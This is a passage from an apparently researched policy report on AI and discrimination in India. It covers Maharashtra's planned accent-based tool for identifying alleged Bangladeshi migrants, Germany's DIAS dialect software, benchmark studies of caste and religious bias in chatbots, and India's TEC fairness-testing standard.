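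Fadnavis said the tool had "a success rate of up to 60%", according to The Observer Post's *Maharashtra developing AI tool with IIT Bombay to identify ‘illegal Bangladeshis’*. He first expected it to reach 100% in four months, according to Singh (2026), in *Maha to get AI tool to detect illegal B'deshi immigrants*. Later that month, he promised a "foolproof" version in six months. Both dates have passed. In December 2026 he told the state assembly in writing that the government was taking steps to introduce a "Voice Recognition System" to identify illegal Bangladeshis, according to Prokerala's *No record of Rohingyas, Bangladeshis involved in drugs or trafficking in 2026*. This is probably the same project, and the wording suggests that police are not yet using it.

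Little else about the project is public. The state's IT minister told Scroll that the chief minister's office was handling it and that he did not have the "finer details". IIT Bombay and the department's top official refused to answer questions, and the developers have not disclosed what recordings they are using. The Tatva's *How Maharashtra plans to use AI to identify suspected illegal migrants* (2026) reports that nobody has explained how police will collect voice samples or whether people will know that software is analysing them. Mhamunkar's *Maharashtra To Form Expert Panel For AI SOPs Within 30 Days* reports that in July the state promised to form an expert committee to write procedures for using AI.

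The legal basis is also unclear. Maitra (2026), in *India Is Using AI to Police Identity and Expel Minorities*, notes that the Immigration and Foreigners Act of 2025 allows the authorities to collect voice data from foreigners. But that power does not obviously cover the people police would test, since police do not know their nationality and most of them would probably be citizens.

### Why an accent does not show nationality

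People on both sides of the border between India and Bangladesh speak Bengali. Adil Hossain, an anthropologist at Azim Premji University, told Scroll that someone from Nadia district in West Bengal speaks the same way as someone from Chuadanga, just across the border. Many Indians in Assam's Barak Valley speak Sylheti, the dialect of Bangladesh's Sylhet district. Millions of people also moved to India after Partition in 1947 and the war of 1971. Gorky Chakraborty of the Institute of Development Studies in Kolkata said they still speak the dialects of the places they left. The Matuas of West Bengal are one such community.

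Bengali speakers from Chittagong, in the far south-east of Bangladesh, sound very different from those from Kolkata, and software could probably learn to tell them apart. A developer who tested the tool on speakers from those two cities might report excellent results, even if it did no better than chance in Nadia. The AI scientist Arijit Mukherjee told Scroll that no unique markers separate Indian from Bangladeshi Bengali, and that a credible tool would need thousands of clips from each region.

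Word choice can depend on religion as well as geography, although Hossain says accent and dialect come "from geography not religion". Many Bengali Muslims call water *pani*, as most Bangladeshis do, while Bengali Hindus usually say *jol*. If the software learned to treat *pani* as a sign of Bangladeshi origin, it would flag Indian Muslims more often than their Hindu neighbours. Maitra expects the tool to become a stand-in for religion in this way. Outsiders cannot test that prediction without access to the software, but the developers could by comparing its results for Hindu and Muslim speakers from the same Indian villages.

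Even a perfect analysis of speech could not establish nationality, because citizenship depends on facts that cannot be inferred from an accent. Suppose a Bangladeshi couple settled in Nadia and had a daughter in June 1987 and a son two years later. The children grew up in the same house and speak alike, but only the daughter is an Indian citizen by birth, because anyone born in India from July 1987 onwards needs at least one parent who is a citizen.

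In 2004 the Language and National Origin Group, an international group of linguists who work on asylum cases, published guidelines accepting that speech can sometimes show where a person grew up, but not the person's nationality. Even where a person grew up is harder to tell from speech if they have since moved. A mason from Murshidabad who has worked in Mumbai for 20 years may mix Hindi and Marathi into his Bengali. A Bangladeshi who knows about the test can just answer in Hindi.

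### Germany's dialect software

The closest comparison is Germany's DIAS system, which the federal asylum office has used since 2017. Germany is the only country that actively uses such software, according to Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026). Officials use it when an asylum seeker over 14 has no identity documents or documents that look false. The applicant describes a picture over the phone in their mother tongue for two or three minutes. The software compares the recording with statistical models of several dialects and gives a probability for each, such as 85% Gulf Arabic and 10% Levantine Arabic. At the asylum interview, an official can then question the applicant about any mismatch.

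DIAS has an easier task than the Maharashtra tool. It sorts Arabic into five broad groups and also recognises Dari and Persian. Levantine Arabic, for example, is spoken in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories, so even a correct result cannot distinguish a Syrian from a Lebanese. According to the German government's 2023 answer to parliament, *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, the software had a recognition rate of about 87% for Arabic dialects in the migration office's own tests. The government said it had no "error rate" for real cases.

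The results differ greatly by nationality. An earlier answer, the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, shows that in the first half of 2022 the software's report did not support the stated origin of 3% of Moroccans, 71% of Sudanese and 72% of Yemenis. The Yemeni figure had been 9% a year earlier. Some applicants may have lied about their origin, and the percentages may be based on few people, since the government withheld only those based on fewer than ten cases. But DIAS has no separate model for Yemeni or Sudanese Arabic, so it may well have misclassified honest applicants. The jump from 9% to 72% should have prompted an investigation before anyone relied on the reports.

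There is little outside evidence on DIAS. A German university evaluated it in 2024, but the results were still unpublished in June 2026. According to Verfassungsblog, the software is least reliable for people from border regions, speakers of minority dialects and people who have lived in several countries. These are also the people whose origin is hardest to establish in other ways. Maitra reports that several EU countries and Turkey tested such technology and decided it was not "mature enough". Mrkaja (2025), in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, found that the asylum office's digital tools, including dialect recognition, were expensive and produced few results. Germany had spent about 3.8 million euros on DIAS by the end of 2021, more than ten times the Maharashtra tool's budget.

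### What a 60% success rate would mean

Fadnavis never defined the 60%. It could be the share of all speakers whom the tool classified correctly, the share of Bangladeshis it caught, or the share of its flags that were right. It also means little without the make-up of the test. If half the test recordings came from Bangladeshis, tossing a coin would score 50%. (Maitra gives 60% as the error rate, which reverses what Fadnavis said.)

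Even on a generous reading, most flags would be wrong. Suppose police screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 are foreign nationals and 9,900 are citizens, and the tool is right 60% of the time for both groups. It flags 60 of the foreign nationals and misses the other 40. It also flags 40% of the citizens, or 3,960 people. Only 60 of the 4,020 people flagged are foreign nationals, which is about 1.5%, compared with 1% if police had picked people at random.

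This is because citizens greatly outnumber foreigners in the group. At 95% accuracy, the tool would flag 95 foreigners and 495 citizens, so about 16% of those flagged would be foreign. It would need to be 99% accurate for both citizens and foreigners for half of those flagged to be foreign.

The share of foreigners among those tested matters greatly, and police operations give a rough idea of it. In August 2026, police in Bengaluru checked 2,944 people in two parts of the city and identified 105 (3.6%) as alleged Bangladeshi nationals, according to Prokerala's *B'luru Police identify 105 Bangladeshi nationals during citywide verification drive* (2026). The table shows the results the tool would have given for the same people, assuming the police were right about all of them.

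| People screened | Foreign nationals | Tool's accuracy | Foreigners flagged | Citizens flagged | Share of flagged people who are foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 60% | 60 | 3,960 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 2,944 | 105 | 60% | 63 | 1,136 | 5% |
| 2,944 | 105 | 95% | 100 | 142 | 41% |

The Bengaluru police had chosen places where they expected to find migrants, so the share among all Bengali speakers is probably lower. They found the 105 by inspecting documents, without speech software. At 60% accuracy, the tool would have saved them about 1,750 document checks but missed 42 of the 105.

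### What a flag can set off

The government has answered these objections by saying that a flag is not proof and only starts a document check. That is a reasonable defence of many screening tools. A state may enforce immigration law, and its police already decide whom to question, sometimes because of their accent. Someone with an Indian passport could clear up a mistake quickly. Fadnavis also told the assembly that police register a case and deport people only after the legal process is complete.

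The law requires a person suspected of being a foreigner to prove otherwise, but a poor migrant worker is unlikely to have a passport. His other papers may not be enough, because the Bombay High Court held in August 2025 that an Aadhaar card, a tax card and a voter card do not by themselves make someone a citizen. If he has a birth certificate, it may be in a village 2,000 kilometres away and may spell his father's name differently from his other papers. Maitra reports that officials have used misspellings and contradictory answers to justify deportations. If West Bengal's voter roll no longer lists him, police may treat that as further evidence against him.

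In the example with 10,000 people, 3,960 citizens would face a document check at 60% accuracy. If only 2% of them could not produce acceptable papers in time, 79 citizens would be at risk of detention, more than the 60 foreigners identified by the tool.

Past expulsions suggest that the later checks don't reliably correct such mistakes. In June 2025 Maharashtra police picked up four men from West Bengal who were living near Mumbai and pushed them into Bangladesh. The authorities later brought them back. Scroll reports that police in several BJP-governed states, including Maharashtra, have expelled Indian citizens without giving them time to prove their citizenship, against the central government's rules.

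The pressure to deport people has also grown. Deccan Chronicle's *Maha Govt. Plans Statewide Crackdown On Bangladeshi Infiltration* reports that Maharashtra deported 202 Bangladeshis in 2024 and 2,376 in 2025, a number that a minister cited with pride. Every police station in Mumbai has five officers assigned to the search, and the state has set aside 200 million rupees for a detention centre. An officer under this pressure, like the election officials in West Bengal, takes less risk by leaving a person flagged than by clearing them.

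Babar Ali Mandal, who makes footwear in a Mumbai slum, moved there from Nadia in 1997. His village is 50 kilometres from the border, and he told Scroll that people there speak much like people across it. If a police officer wrongly suspected him, his neighbours might persuade the officer otherwise, and a different officer might not suspect him at all. The software would probably flag him every time, because his accent would not change. His only protection would be a record of the first check that other police stations had to accept, and the state has not announced one.

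It is also unclear how he could complain. In The Quint's *Can an Algorithm Decide Who Belongs?*, Avanti Deshpande and Jhanvi Anam, lawyers at the digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, ask what would happen if a person's documents contradicted the software. Iram and Hannan (2026) argue in *Citizenship at the Altar of Algorithms* that people could not contest a result whose basis they cannot see, and that this would violate the right to fair procedure under Article 21. Article 21 protects foreigners as well as citizens.

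### When better accuracy does not help

The better the Maharashtra tool became at recognising dialects, the more reliably it would flag Indians who share a dialect with Bangladeshis. Greater accuracy would therefore not make it fairer, as it would a helpline that fails Maithili speakers. Suppose that 3,000 of the 9,900 citizens in the example speak a dialect found on both sides of the border, as do all 100 foreigners. A tool that recognised every dialect perfectly and flagged this one would flag 3,100 people, of whom about 3% would be foreign. More recordings could not improve that result, because the citizens and foreigners it flagged would speak the same dialect.

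A second objection would hold even if speech did reveal nationality. Police would test people because they speak Bengali, so Bengali-speaking citizens, unlike Marathi speakers, would have to keep proving their right to live in Mumbai. Deshpande and Anam argue that choosing whom to scrutinize is never a purely technical decision. A wrongly flagged man who goes home the same afternoon still loses a day's wages, and his employer or landlord may have seen the police take him away.

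Maitra opposes the tool even if it became "foolproof", and Deshpande and Anam do not condone any use of AI in decisions about citizenship. Forbidding police to stop people because of their accent, with or without software, would be a better remedy for profiling than auditing the tool. The best argument against banning the tool is that police would still judge accents by ear and keep no record of their mistakes, while an independent auditor could measure the software's errors. This argument is weak because the state has neither published an error rate nor invited an audit, and even an audit could only document that the tool flags people from the border districts.

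A ban on all AI in this field would probably go too far. In 2022, 78% of DIAS reports supported what the applicant had said, which may help a refugee who has lost her passport. She has also asked the state for protection and can respond in an interview, whereas a man whom police stop in a Mumbai market has not asked the state for anything. It would make more sense to bar the use of AI to choose people for nationality checks by how they speak. The European Union's AI Act already prohibits some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, however accurate the software is.

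Dialect recognition also has good uses. A helpline that could recognise Sylheti could send the caller to a recogniser trained on it, or to a clerk who speaks it. Developers would need recordings from the border districts, labelled by place, to build such a helpline, and police software would need the same recordings. Iram and Hannan suggest that the Maharashtra tool's training data may include public speech collections. If so, people who recorded their speech so that public services would understand them may have helped to build a tool for deporting their neighbours. Others may refuse to be recorded, or avoid voice services, unless the law forbids using recordings for this purpose.

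## Caste and religious bias in commercial chatbots

Far more people in India use commercial chatbots than government ones. Bharat-VISTAAR, a government chatbot, had served about 300,000 farmers by August 2026, while OpenAI's ChatGPT already had more than 100 million weekly users in the country in February. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether language models treat castes and religions differently. They have repeatedly found that the models reproduce caste stereotypes, but the extent of the effect on users is harder to show.

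### How Indians came to use them

India now has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, according to OpenAI's managing director there, Prabhjeet Singh. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) reports that the number of weekly users in India has doubled since January but that Singh gave no total. If India had 80 to 100 million weekly users in January, it now has 160 to 200 million.

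Low prices explain much of this growth. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go for less than five dollars a month. It then gave a free year of the plan to anyone in India who signed up from November 4, 2025, according to 杨亮 (2026), in *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场*. Gupta (2026) reports in *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* that the company has since decided to show ads to Indian users of Go and the free version. Phone companies give away AI too. In July 2025 Airtel began offering its roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity's paid plan, and that October Reliance Jio began adding 18 months of Google's Gemini to some of its 5G plans.

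Singh says further growth depends on Hindi and regional languages, and also mentions voice and products for cheap Android phones. If this approach works, the next users will on average have less schooling and speak less English than the first 100 million.

Companies also use language models to talk to their customers. OpenAI's business customers in India are moving from trials to large-scale use, according to 凤凰网's *印度ChatGPT周活跃用户超美国，登顶全球最大市场* (2026). Sarvam sells voice agents that hold phone conversations in Indian languages, and in 2026 released an open language model, Sarvam 105B. A Reserve Bank of India committee reported in 2025 that about a fifth of the 612 financial firms it surveyed were using or developing AI, most often for customer support. A bank's customers usually don't know which model is answering them, so they can't avoid one with a poor record.

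### Swapping one word in a sentence

Most tests of caste and religious bias change one word and check whether the model's answer changes. Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, were the first to apply this method broadly to India. They took sentences from Indian news and magazine articles and replaced the identity word in each, so that "Gujarati people love food" became "Kashmiri people love food". They ran the sentences through a widely used model that scores text as positive or negative. The score should stay the same because only the identity word changed.

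The researchers used 1,050 sentences for caste and 1,200 for religion. The words "dalit", "obc" (Other Backward Classes), "muslim" and "hindu" lowered the score, while "jain" and "christian" raised it, so the religious bias did not simply favour the majority. The model was small and had learned to score text from English-language film reviews, so these results are stronger evidence that the method works than that today's chatbots share these biases.

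Another of their experiments showed that the choice of names can hide a bias. The team compared MuRIL, a Google model trained on more Indian text, with another Google model by counting how many words each linked mainly to men's or women's names. MuRIL seemed less biased than the other model when tested with 300 American names, such as Mary and John, but showed more gender stereotyping with 300 Indian names, such as Pooja and Rahul. It was better at recognising Indian names and had also learned the stereotypes associated with them. A company that tested only with American names would therefore have chosen the more biased model for use in India.

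### Progress on their agenda

Bhatt and colleagues proposed research on India's social divisions, the gaps in technology for its languages, and Indian values. Researchers have made the most progress on social divisions. Newer tests cover tribes, disability and the difference between cities and villages. *DECASTE* (Vijayaraghavan, Vosoughi and colleagues) tested nine models for caste stereotypes in social, economic, educational and political settings. But most tests still vary one identity at a time, so they cannot show whether a model treats Dalit women worse than its separate results for Dalits and for women would suggest.

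Models have also become better at Indian languages. OpenAI tests its own with IndQA, a set of 2,278 questions about Indian culture in 12 languages. *Introducing IndQA* reports significant improvement but "substantial room" for more. The test measures knowledge, and as MuRIL showed, a model that knows more about India may also have learned more of the country's prejudices.

Every test of bias needs a decision about what a fair answer is, but the values behind that decision have received the least attention. *AMBEDKAR* (Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues, 2025) takes its values from Articles 14 to 17 of the Constitution. In its method, a small model proposes several next words. A larger model calculates how likely each word is given the original text and given an altered version, then picks the word whose likelihood changes least. This reduced the paper's measure of bias by up to 26 percentage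 points.

However, that measure counts how often a model correctly predicts a caste or religion that the researchers removed from a news passage. In their example, a community in Uttar Pradesh protests against cuts to job quotas, and the model predicts "Dalit". Anyone who follows Indian news might guess the same, so a lower score could mean that the model is less biased or just that it is worse at interpreting the passage.

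### When a model has to choose

*FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent test of stereotypes, covering 85 castes, religions, regional groups and tribes. Annotators from different parts of India listed stereotypes from their own experience, and five sociologists reviewed them. OpenAI's GPT-4o then drafted scenarios, of which human checkers kept 20,000. The team tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral.

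In one task, a model must choose the more plausible of two sentences that differ only in a person's religion or caste, such as two versions of a sentence about a man who picks a tourist's pocket. In another, it reads about an incident involving two people and must choose who was responsible, although nothing in the text points to either. The remaining task asks for advice or a longer piece of writing, which another model evaluates.

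In the plausibility task, models picked Dalits in nearly 70% of the comparisons about crime and Brahmins in less than 35%. Across the tasks, they matched Dalits with stereotypes about inferior work nearly 72% of the time, and Brahmins nearly 40%. A model choosing at random among two people and a refusal would pick each option 33% of the time.

Nawale and colleagues regard refusing to choose as the ideal response, but how often the models refused depended heavily on the question. In negative scenarios about caste, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 8% of the time when asked to pick the more plausible version and 83% of the time when asked to pick the person responsible. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 90% on the first task to 61% on the second. When the researchers added a "none of the above" option to the plausibility task, all four models they tried refused more often.

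The format therefore makes models look more willing to judge people by caste than they might otherwise be. But it cannot explain why they pick Dalits so much more often than Brahmins for crimes, because a fair model that had to choose would pick both equally often.

In *IndiCASA*, Santhosh G S, Akshay Govind S and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences with a gap, such as one about a family in a luxurious mansion, and let them fill in any caste instead of choosing from fixed options. A second model, trained on 2,575 sentences that language experts and social scientists had checked, then measured whether each completed sentence was closer to known stereotypes or to sentences that contradict them. All the open models they tested showed some bias, so forced choices are not the only cause.

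The two studies disagree about religion. Santhosh G S and colleagues found less bias on religion than on most other subjects and suggest that developers worldwide have worked harder to reduce it. *FairI Tales* found the strongest stereotypes on religion and caste. The studies used different models and methods, and a company should not conclude from either one that its chatbot is safe on religion.

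### A changed surname

In 2025 Dhiraj Singha, a Dalit sociologist from West Bengal, asked ChatGPT to correct the English in a fellowship application. It also changed his surname to Sharma, a name associated with privileged castes. Christopher (2025) reported the case in *OpenAI è molto popolare in India*, the Italian edition of an MIT Technology Review investigation, and then tested OpenAI's models for caste bias. DW also reported the case.

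The investigation gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, 105 English sentences with a blank to fill with either "Dalit" or "Brahmin". GPT-5 chose the stereotypical word in 80 of them, or 76%. For example, it tended to choose "Dalit" for a sewage cleaner and "Brahmin" for a clever person. The older GPT-4o refused to complete 42% of the sentences, whereas GPT-5 hardly ever refused. OpenAI's video generator, Sora, answered the request "a Dalit job" with pictures of dark-skinned men holding brooms or standing in manholes.

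OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions about these findings, but referred it to published information about how Sora was trained and evaluated. It did not dispute the results or explain why GPT-5 refused less often than its predecessor.

The sentences came from an earlier study, *Indian-BhED* (Khandelwal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2023), which found that three older OpenAI models preferred the caste stereotype in 63% to 79% of cases. With only 105 sentences, GPT-5's score has a margin of error of about eight points either way. GPT-5 could be somewhat better or worse than the older models, but there is no sign of a large improvement.

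The example of the sewage cleaner also shows why a stereotyped completion is weak evidence of harm. In 2024 the government reported on a survey of about 38,000 sewer and septic tank workers, of whom about 69% belonged to the Scheduled Castes. "Dalit" is therefore a statistically likely answer when a model is asked who does this work. But those workers make up only about one in 7,700 of the more than 200 million people in the Scheduled Castes. The harm comes when a model infers occupation from caste, for instance by suggesting cleaning jobs to a Dalit graduate, and a fill-in-the-blank test does not show whether it would do so.

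Tests of ordinary tasks come closer to showing this. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, describes a small audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude. In one prompt, Rohan Kamble introduces himself in an email as "a Dalit researcher", and Gemini's polished version left out the word "Dalit". Claude kept the word in one person's biography but deleted it from another's, while Grok usually kept it. Grok did worse when asked to name someone who cleans latrines by hand, a practice that is illegal but persists. It suggested Ramesh Valmiki, whose surname belongs to communities long forced into this work.

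The audit reports neither the model versions nor how many times it ran each prompt. In one comparison of two entrepreneurs, the first name changed as well as the surname, so caste may not explain the difference between the stories. The editing results are more convincing because anyone can see that the word was in the original and is missing from the new version. Some applicants would prefer to leave out their caste, since an employer might hold it against them. But that is their decision, and a busy applicant may not notice that the software has removed the word.

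### Whose weddings get described

A model can also leave people out without saying anything unpleasant about them. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, for 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. They compared the religions and castes in the stories with those of each state's population.

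In the birth stories set in Uttar Pradesh, the share of families from "General" castes, those outside the official categories of disadvantaged groups, was 54 percentage points higher than in the population. The researchers then showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. This brought caste shares close to the real ones in Rajasthan, but General castes remained heavily overrepresented in Uttar Pradesh. The model also overrepresented Hindus in all four states, and asking for variety helped with this only in Odisha.

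Seth and colleagues suggest that when one group appears somewhat more often than others in the training text, the model writes about that group almost exclusively. This could explain the results for religion. If 80% of the weddings in the training text are Hindu, a model that always writes the most likely story will describe only Hindu weddings. For caste, the training text probably also overrepresents General castes, because they are a minority in Uttar Pradesh and would not otherwise appear more often than other groups.

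Asking for variety also produced mistakes. The model invented caste names, most often in the stories about Odisha, where the rate was 18%. Marriages between castes were far more common than in real life, probably because the model picked the bride's and groom's castes independently.

The pattern matters more when a textbook publisher or an advertising agency generates such material in bulk than when one person asks a chatbot for a story. A single story about a Brahmin wedding is not unfair to anyone, and few people will ask for a hundred of them. The publisher or agency could explicitly ask for Muslim or Dalit families, but an editor would first have to notice that they are missing.

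### What salary should I expect?

*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to everyday use. It tested the economic advice nine models gave about salaries, raises, job offers and freelance prices in the technology industry. Seven of the eight researchers work at Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a university in Kerala, and the eighth works at the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar. They published their prompts, so others can repeat the test.

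1. Write a description of a new computer science graduate. One has a degree from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi and an average grade of 9.1 out of 10. Six colleges and three grades give 18 descriptions.
2. Put a statement of identity in front of it, such as "I belong to the Brahmin caste", "I am a Dalit" or "I am from a village". There are 87 of these, covering caste, religion, region, gender, disability and type of place.
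3. Ask what salary in rupees the graduate should expect from campus recruitment. Use three wordings, each in English and in Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians write online. This makes 9,396 prompts (87 × 18 × 3 × 2).
4. Send each prompt to the model separately and record the number it gives. Set the model's randomness to zero and, where possible, turn off its extended reasoning.
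5. Compare the answers for every pair of identities of the same kind, such as two castes, keeping the description, wording and language the same. Divide the difference by the average of the two answers.

The four types of question make up 39,150 prompts. If a model tells a Brahmin graduate to expect 1.1 million rupees and a Dalit graduate to expect 900,000, the gap is 20% of the average of the two figures. The average gap across the nine models was 20.2%.

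| Model | Average gap, both languages | English | Hinglish | Consistency of ranking (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 7.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.8% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 12.5% | 11.3% | 0.27 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.5% | 11.7% | 15.2% | 0.21 |
| GLM 5.1 | 18.5% | 16.5% | 20.4% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 18.9% | 19.0% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 28.5% | 30.0% | 26.9% | 0.18 |
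| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.7% | 26.7% | 38.7% | 0.11 |
| Sarvam 105B | 37.9% | 39.8% | 36.0% | 0.12 |

The last column shows how consistently a model orders the identities, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same order every time).

### How to read a 20% gap

The 20% average gap measures the size of salary differences between groups, regardless of which group gets more. A higher salary for a Dalit than for a Brahmin counts the same as a lower one, so the gap is not a 20% penalty for disadvantaged groups. A model that gave everyone a random salary would have a large gap without favouring any group.

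When the researchers reworded a question, Sarvam's model ranked identities in an order almost unrelated to its previous one. Its answers are probably more unstable than prejudiced, although figures that vary this much are of little use to anyone seeking advice. Claude Opus 4.7 showed much smaller gaps between identities but ranked them more consistently, so a person from a low-ranked group would repeatedly get a slightly low figure.

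The test needs a control to separate bias from instability. Researchers could add an irrelevant fact, such as the graduate's favourite sport, and measure how much the answer changes. Only the part of the gap that exceeds this change would be an effect of identity.

Some of the gaps favour particular groups. Several models gave higher figures to people who said they had no disability than to otherwise identical people with an intellectual disability. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave lower figures to Muslims, Christians and Sikhs than to Jains, while Claude Opus 4.7 treated the religions about equally. Models often told freelancers to charge a client in a big city more than a client in a village. A freelancer could defend this as sensible pricing, so not every gap is unfair.

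The same percentage can also mean very different amounts of money. Raises of 8% and 10% count as a gap of 22%, but for an engineer who earns 1.4 million rupees a year, the difference is 28,000 rupees. A 22% gap in the salary itself would be worth about 310,000 rupees. Most models had their largest gaps on raises, so the average makes the likely losses look bigger than they are.

Nair and colleagues also told the models to be fair and unbiased when estimating starting salaries. In English, this reduced Sarvam's gap from 46.8% to 34.9%, still the largest, but GLM 5.1's gap grew in both languages. As with the requests for a different story, a company cannot rely on such an instruction without testing it.

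The test's main weakness as a guide to real use is that few people mention their caste when they ask about a salary. But a chatbot may still receive signals of caste, such as a surname in an uploaded CV or a village mentioned in an earlier conversation. The obvious next step is to repeat the test with names instead of explicit statements. The gaps might well be smaller, since a name is a weaker signal, but they would affect far more people.

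### Other languages and newer models

Most of these studies tested models only in English, which can mislead. DeepSeek's gap was 12 points larger in Hinglish than in English, while Claude Haiku's was five points smaller. Tests of five families of open models have found significantly more bias in Indian languages than in English. The people OpenAI now hopes to attract will write or speak in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali, so the English results probably understate the bias they will encounter.

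A company also cannot assume that the small version of a model behaves like the large one. GPT-5.4 mini's average gap was 50% larger than GPT-5.4's. In *FairI Tales*, GPT-4o refused to choose in 90% of the negative plausibility scenarios about caste, but GPT-4o mini refused in less than 1%. Small versions do not always do worse, since the small version of Claude did about as well as the large one in *RupeeBias*. But companies often use small models for customer service because they cost less, so the published results for a large model may not apply to the chatbot their customers use.

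It is hard to tell whether bias is falling, because developers have replaced most of the models in these studies and each study used its own questions and scoring. Running the same prompts on every new version would show a trend, and it would take little effort because the prompts are public. However, a developer could train a model to do well on public prompts. A test of caste bias could prevent this by keeping most of its prompts private, as Voice of India does with its recordings.

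### When the state is the customer

Few Indian laws stop a company from offering a chatbot that gives Dalits worse advice, but the Constitution binds a public body even when it buys its model from a company. Public bodies are starting to work with these companies. In March 2025 the Aadhaar authority signed an agreement with Sarvam for automated voice conversations with people who use its services. That August OpenAI promised about 500,000 ChatGPT licences for Indian teachers and students, partly through the education ministry. OpenAI also plans more work with Indian governments, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

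The Aadhaar authority has good reason to test Sarvam's software on its own calls, because one of the authority's employees helped to write *RupeeBias*, the study in which Sarvam's model had the largest gaps. The results do not carry over directly, since a call about a change of address does not involve a salary estimate and the authority may be using a different Sarvam model.

Suppose a state employment office offers career advice through a commercial model, and Dalit graduates are advised to aim for lower salaries than Brahmins with the same degree. Nobody has refused the graduates anything, and none of them sees the advice others get. The state can find the difference by swapping the identity words in its prompts. If it never checks, a claimant could run the same test from a phone and bring the results to court as evidence of indirect discrimination. The state would struggle to defend the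 practice, because it could have removed names and castes before sending questions to the model.

Removing caste terms from users' questions does not suit every service. A student who asks about scholarships for the Scheduled Castes needs an answer that takes caste into account, and a chatbot that removed the word "Dalit" from the question might not mention those scholarships. The state could instead determine eligibility with fixed rules and use the model only to explain the result.

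A ministry may prefer an Indian model so that personal data stays in the country and no foreign company can cut off the service, but the only Indian model in *RupeeBias* did worst. At the Delhi AI summit in February 2026, leading developers promised more testing in different languages, but a developer's general tests will not cover a particular state's scholarship rules or how its residents ask about them. The supplier may also replace the model a month after the state has tested it, leaving the state with results for software the service no longer uses.

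## Fairness checks before release

India has had a national standard for testing the fairness of AI systems since July 2023. No law requires anyone to use it, and it works better for software that approves or rejects people than for conversational software. Most of the other checks proposed by governments and companies are also voluntary. A state that wants to test a helpline or chatbot before launching it can borrow from several of these schemes, but none provides a complete test.

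### The national standard

In 2022, the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of the Department of Telecommunications, asked the public for suggestions on a scheme for assessing the fairness of AI systems. It called the scheme voluntary but said that checking fairness "would become a legal requirement" when governments or courts use AI, according to Indian Bureaucracy's *TEC initiates fairness assessment of AI/ Machine Learning Systems*. The constitutional guarantee of equality gives public bodies a good reason to check, but no statute specifies this standard or any other.

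The centre published the standard as TEC 57050:2023. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), two of whom are TEC officials, describe its three steps in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*.

1. Answer a questionnaire about where bias could enter, such as the training data, the design of the model or the conditions in which people will use it. The answers put the system in a high, medium or low risk class, which helps determine how much test data it needs and how large a gap is acceptable.
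2. Choose measures of fairness that suit the system's purpose, and set a threshold for each.
3. Test the system, including in scenarios that could arise in real use, and compare the outcomes for different groups, such as men and women.

The tester then combines the measures into two ratings. The Bias Index shows how unequal the outcomes are for one characteristic, such as gender, and the Fairness Score covers all the characteristics together. The standard also includes a template for reporting the results.

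### One gap, several numbers

Suppose a model approves loans for 80 of 100 urban applicants and 60 of 100 rural ones. The difference in approval rates is 20 percentage points, and the ratio is 0.75 (60 ÷ 80). Under the "four-fifths rule", which US agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. With only 100 applicants in each group, the difference has a margin of error of about 12 points.

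These figures do not show whether the model made mistakes. If 80 urban applicants and 60 rural ones could afford the loan, and the model approved exactly those people, every decision was right. If 80 could afford it in each group, the model wrongly refused 20 rural applicants. A measure called equal opportunity separates the two cases by comparing approval rates only among people who qualify. In the second case, the rates are 100% for urban applicants and 75% for rural ones. To use this measure, the tester has to know who qualified, which for a welfare scheme may mean visiting people at home.

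*Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022) introduced the two ratings that the standard uses. To calculate the Bias Index, the tester finds each measure's distance from its ideal value, which is 0 for a difference and 1 for a ratio, then squares the distances, averages the squares and takes the square root. In the loan example, the distances are 0.20 and 0.25, so the index is √((0.20² + 0.25²) ÷ 2), or about 0.23. To calculate the Fairness Score, the tester combines the indices for all the characteristics in the same way and subtracts the result from 1. If the tester examines only the urban–rural gap, the score is 0.77.

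The 2022 paper counts a score of 0.9 or more as fair. A lender could raise its score to 0.91 by also testing five characteristics that showed no gap, without approving one more rural applicant. The Bias Index for rural applicants would still be 0.23, so a buyer should ask for every index as well as the score.

The paper's own experiments show a similar problem. One credit model passed the cutoff with a score of 0.914, although the rate at which it wrongly rated bad risks as good differed by about 17 points between men and women. An insurance model narrowly failed with 0.888, although the paper found no significant bias in it. In that model's training data, roughly 10% of women and 14% of men wanted vehicle insurance. The difference is small, but the ratio of only 0.75 lowered the score.

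### Who may audit, and who has

An organisation can use the standard to assess its own system or hire an independent auditor, according to OpenGov Asia's *India Advancing Responsible AI*. If a developer refuses to share its training data, the 2022 paper suggests that the auditor test only the outcomes and state on the certificate what they did not check.

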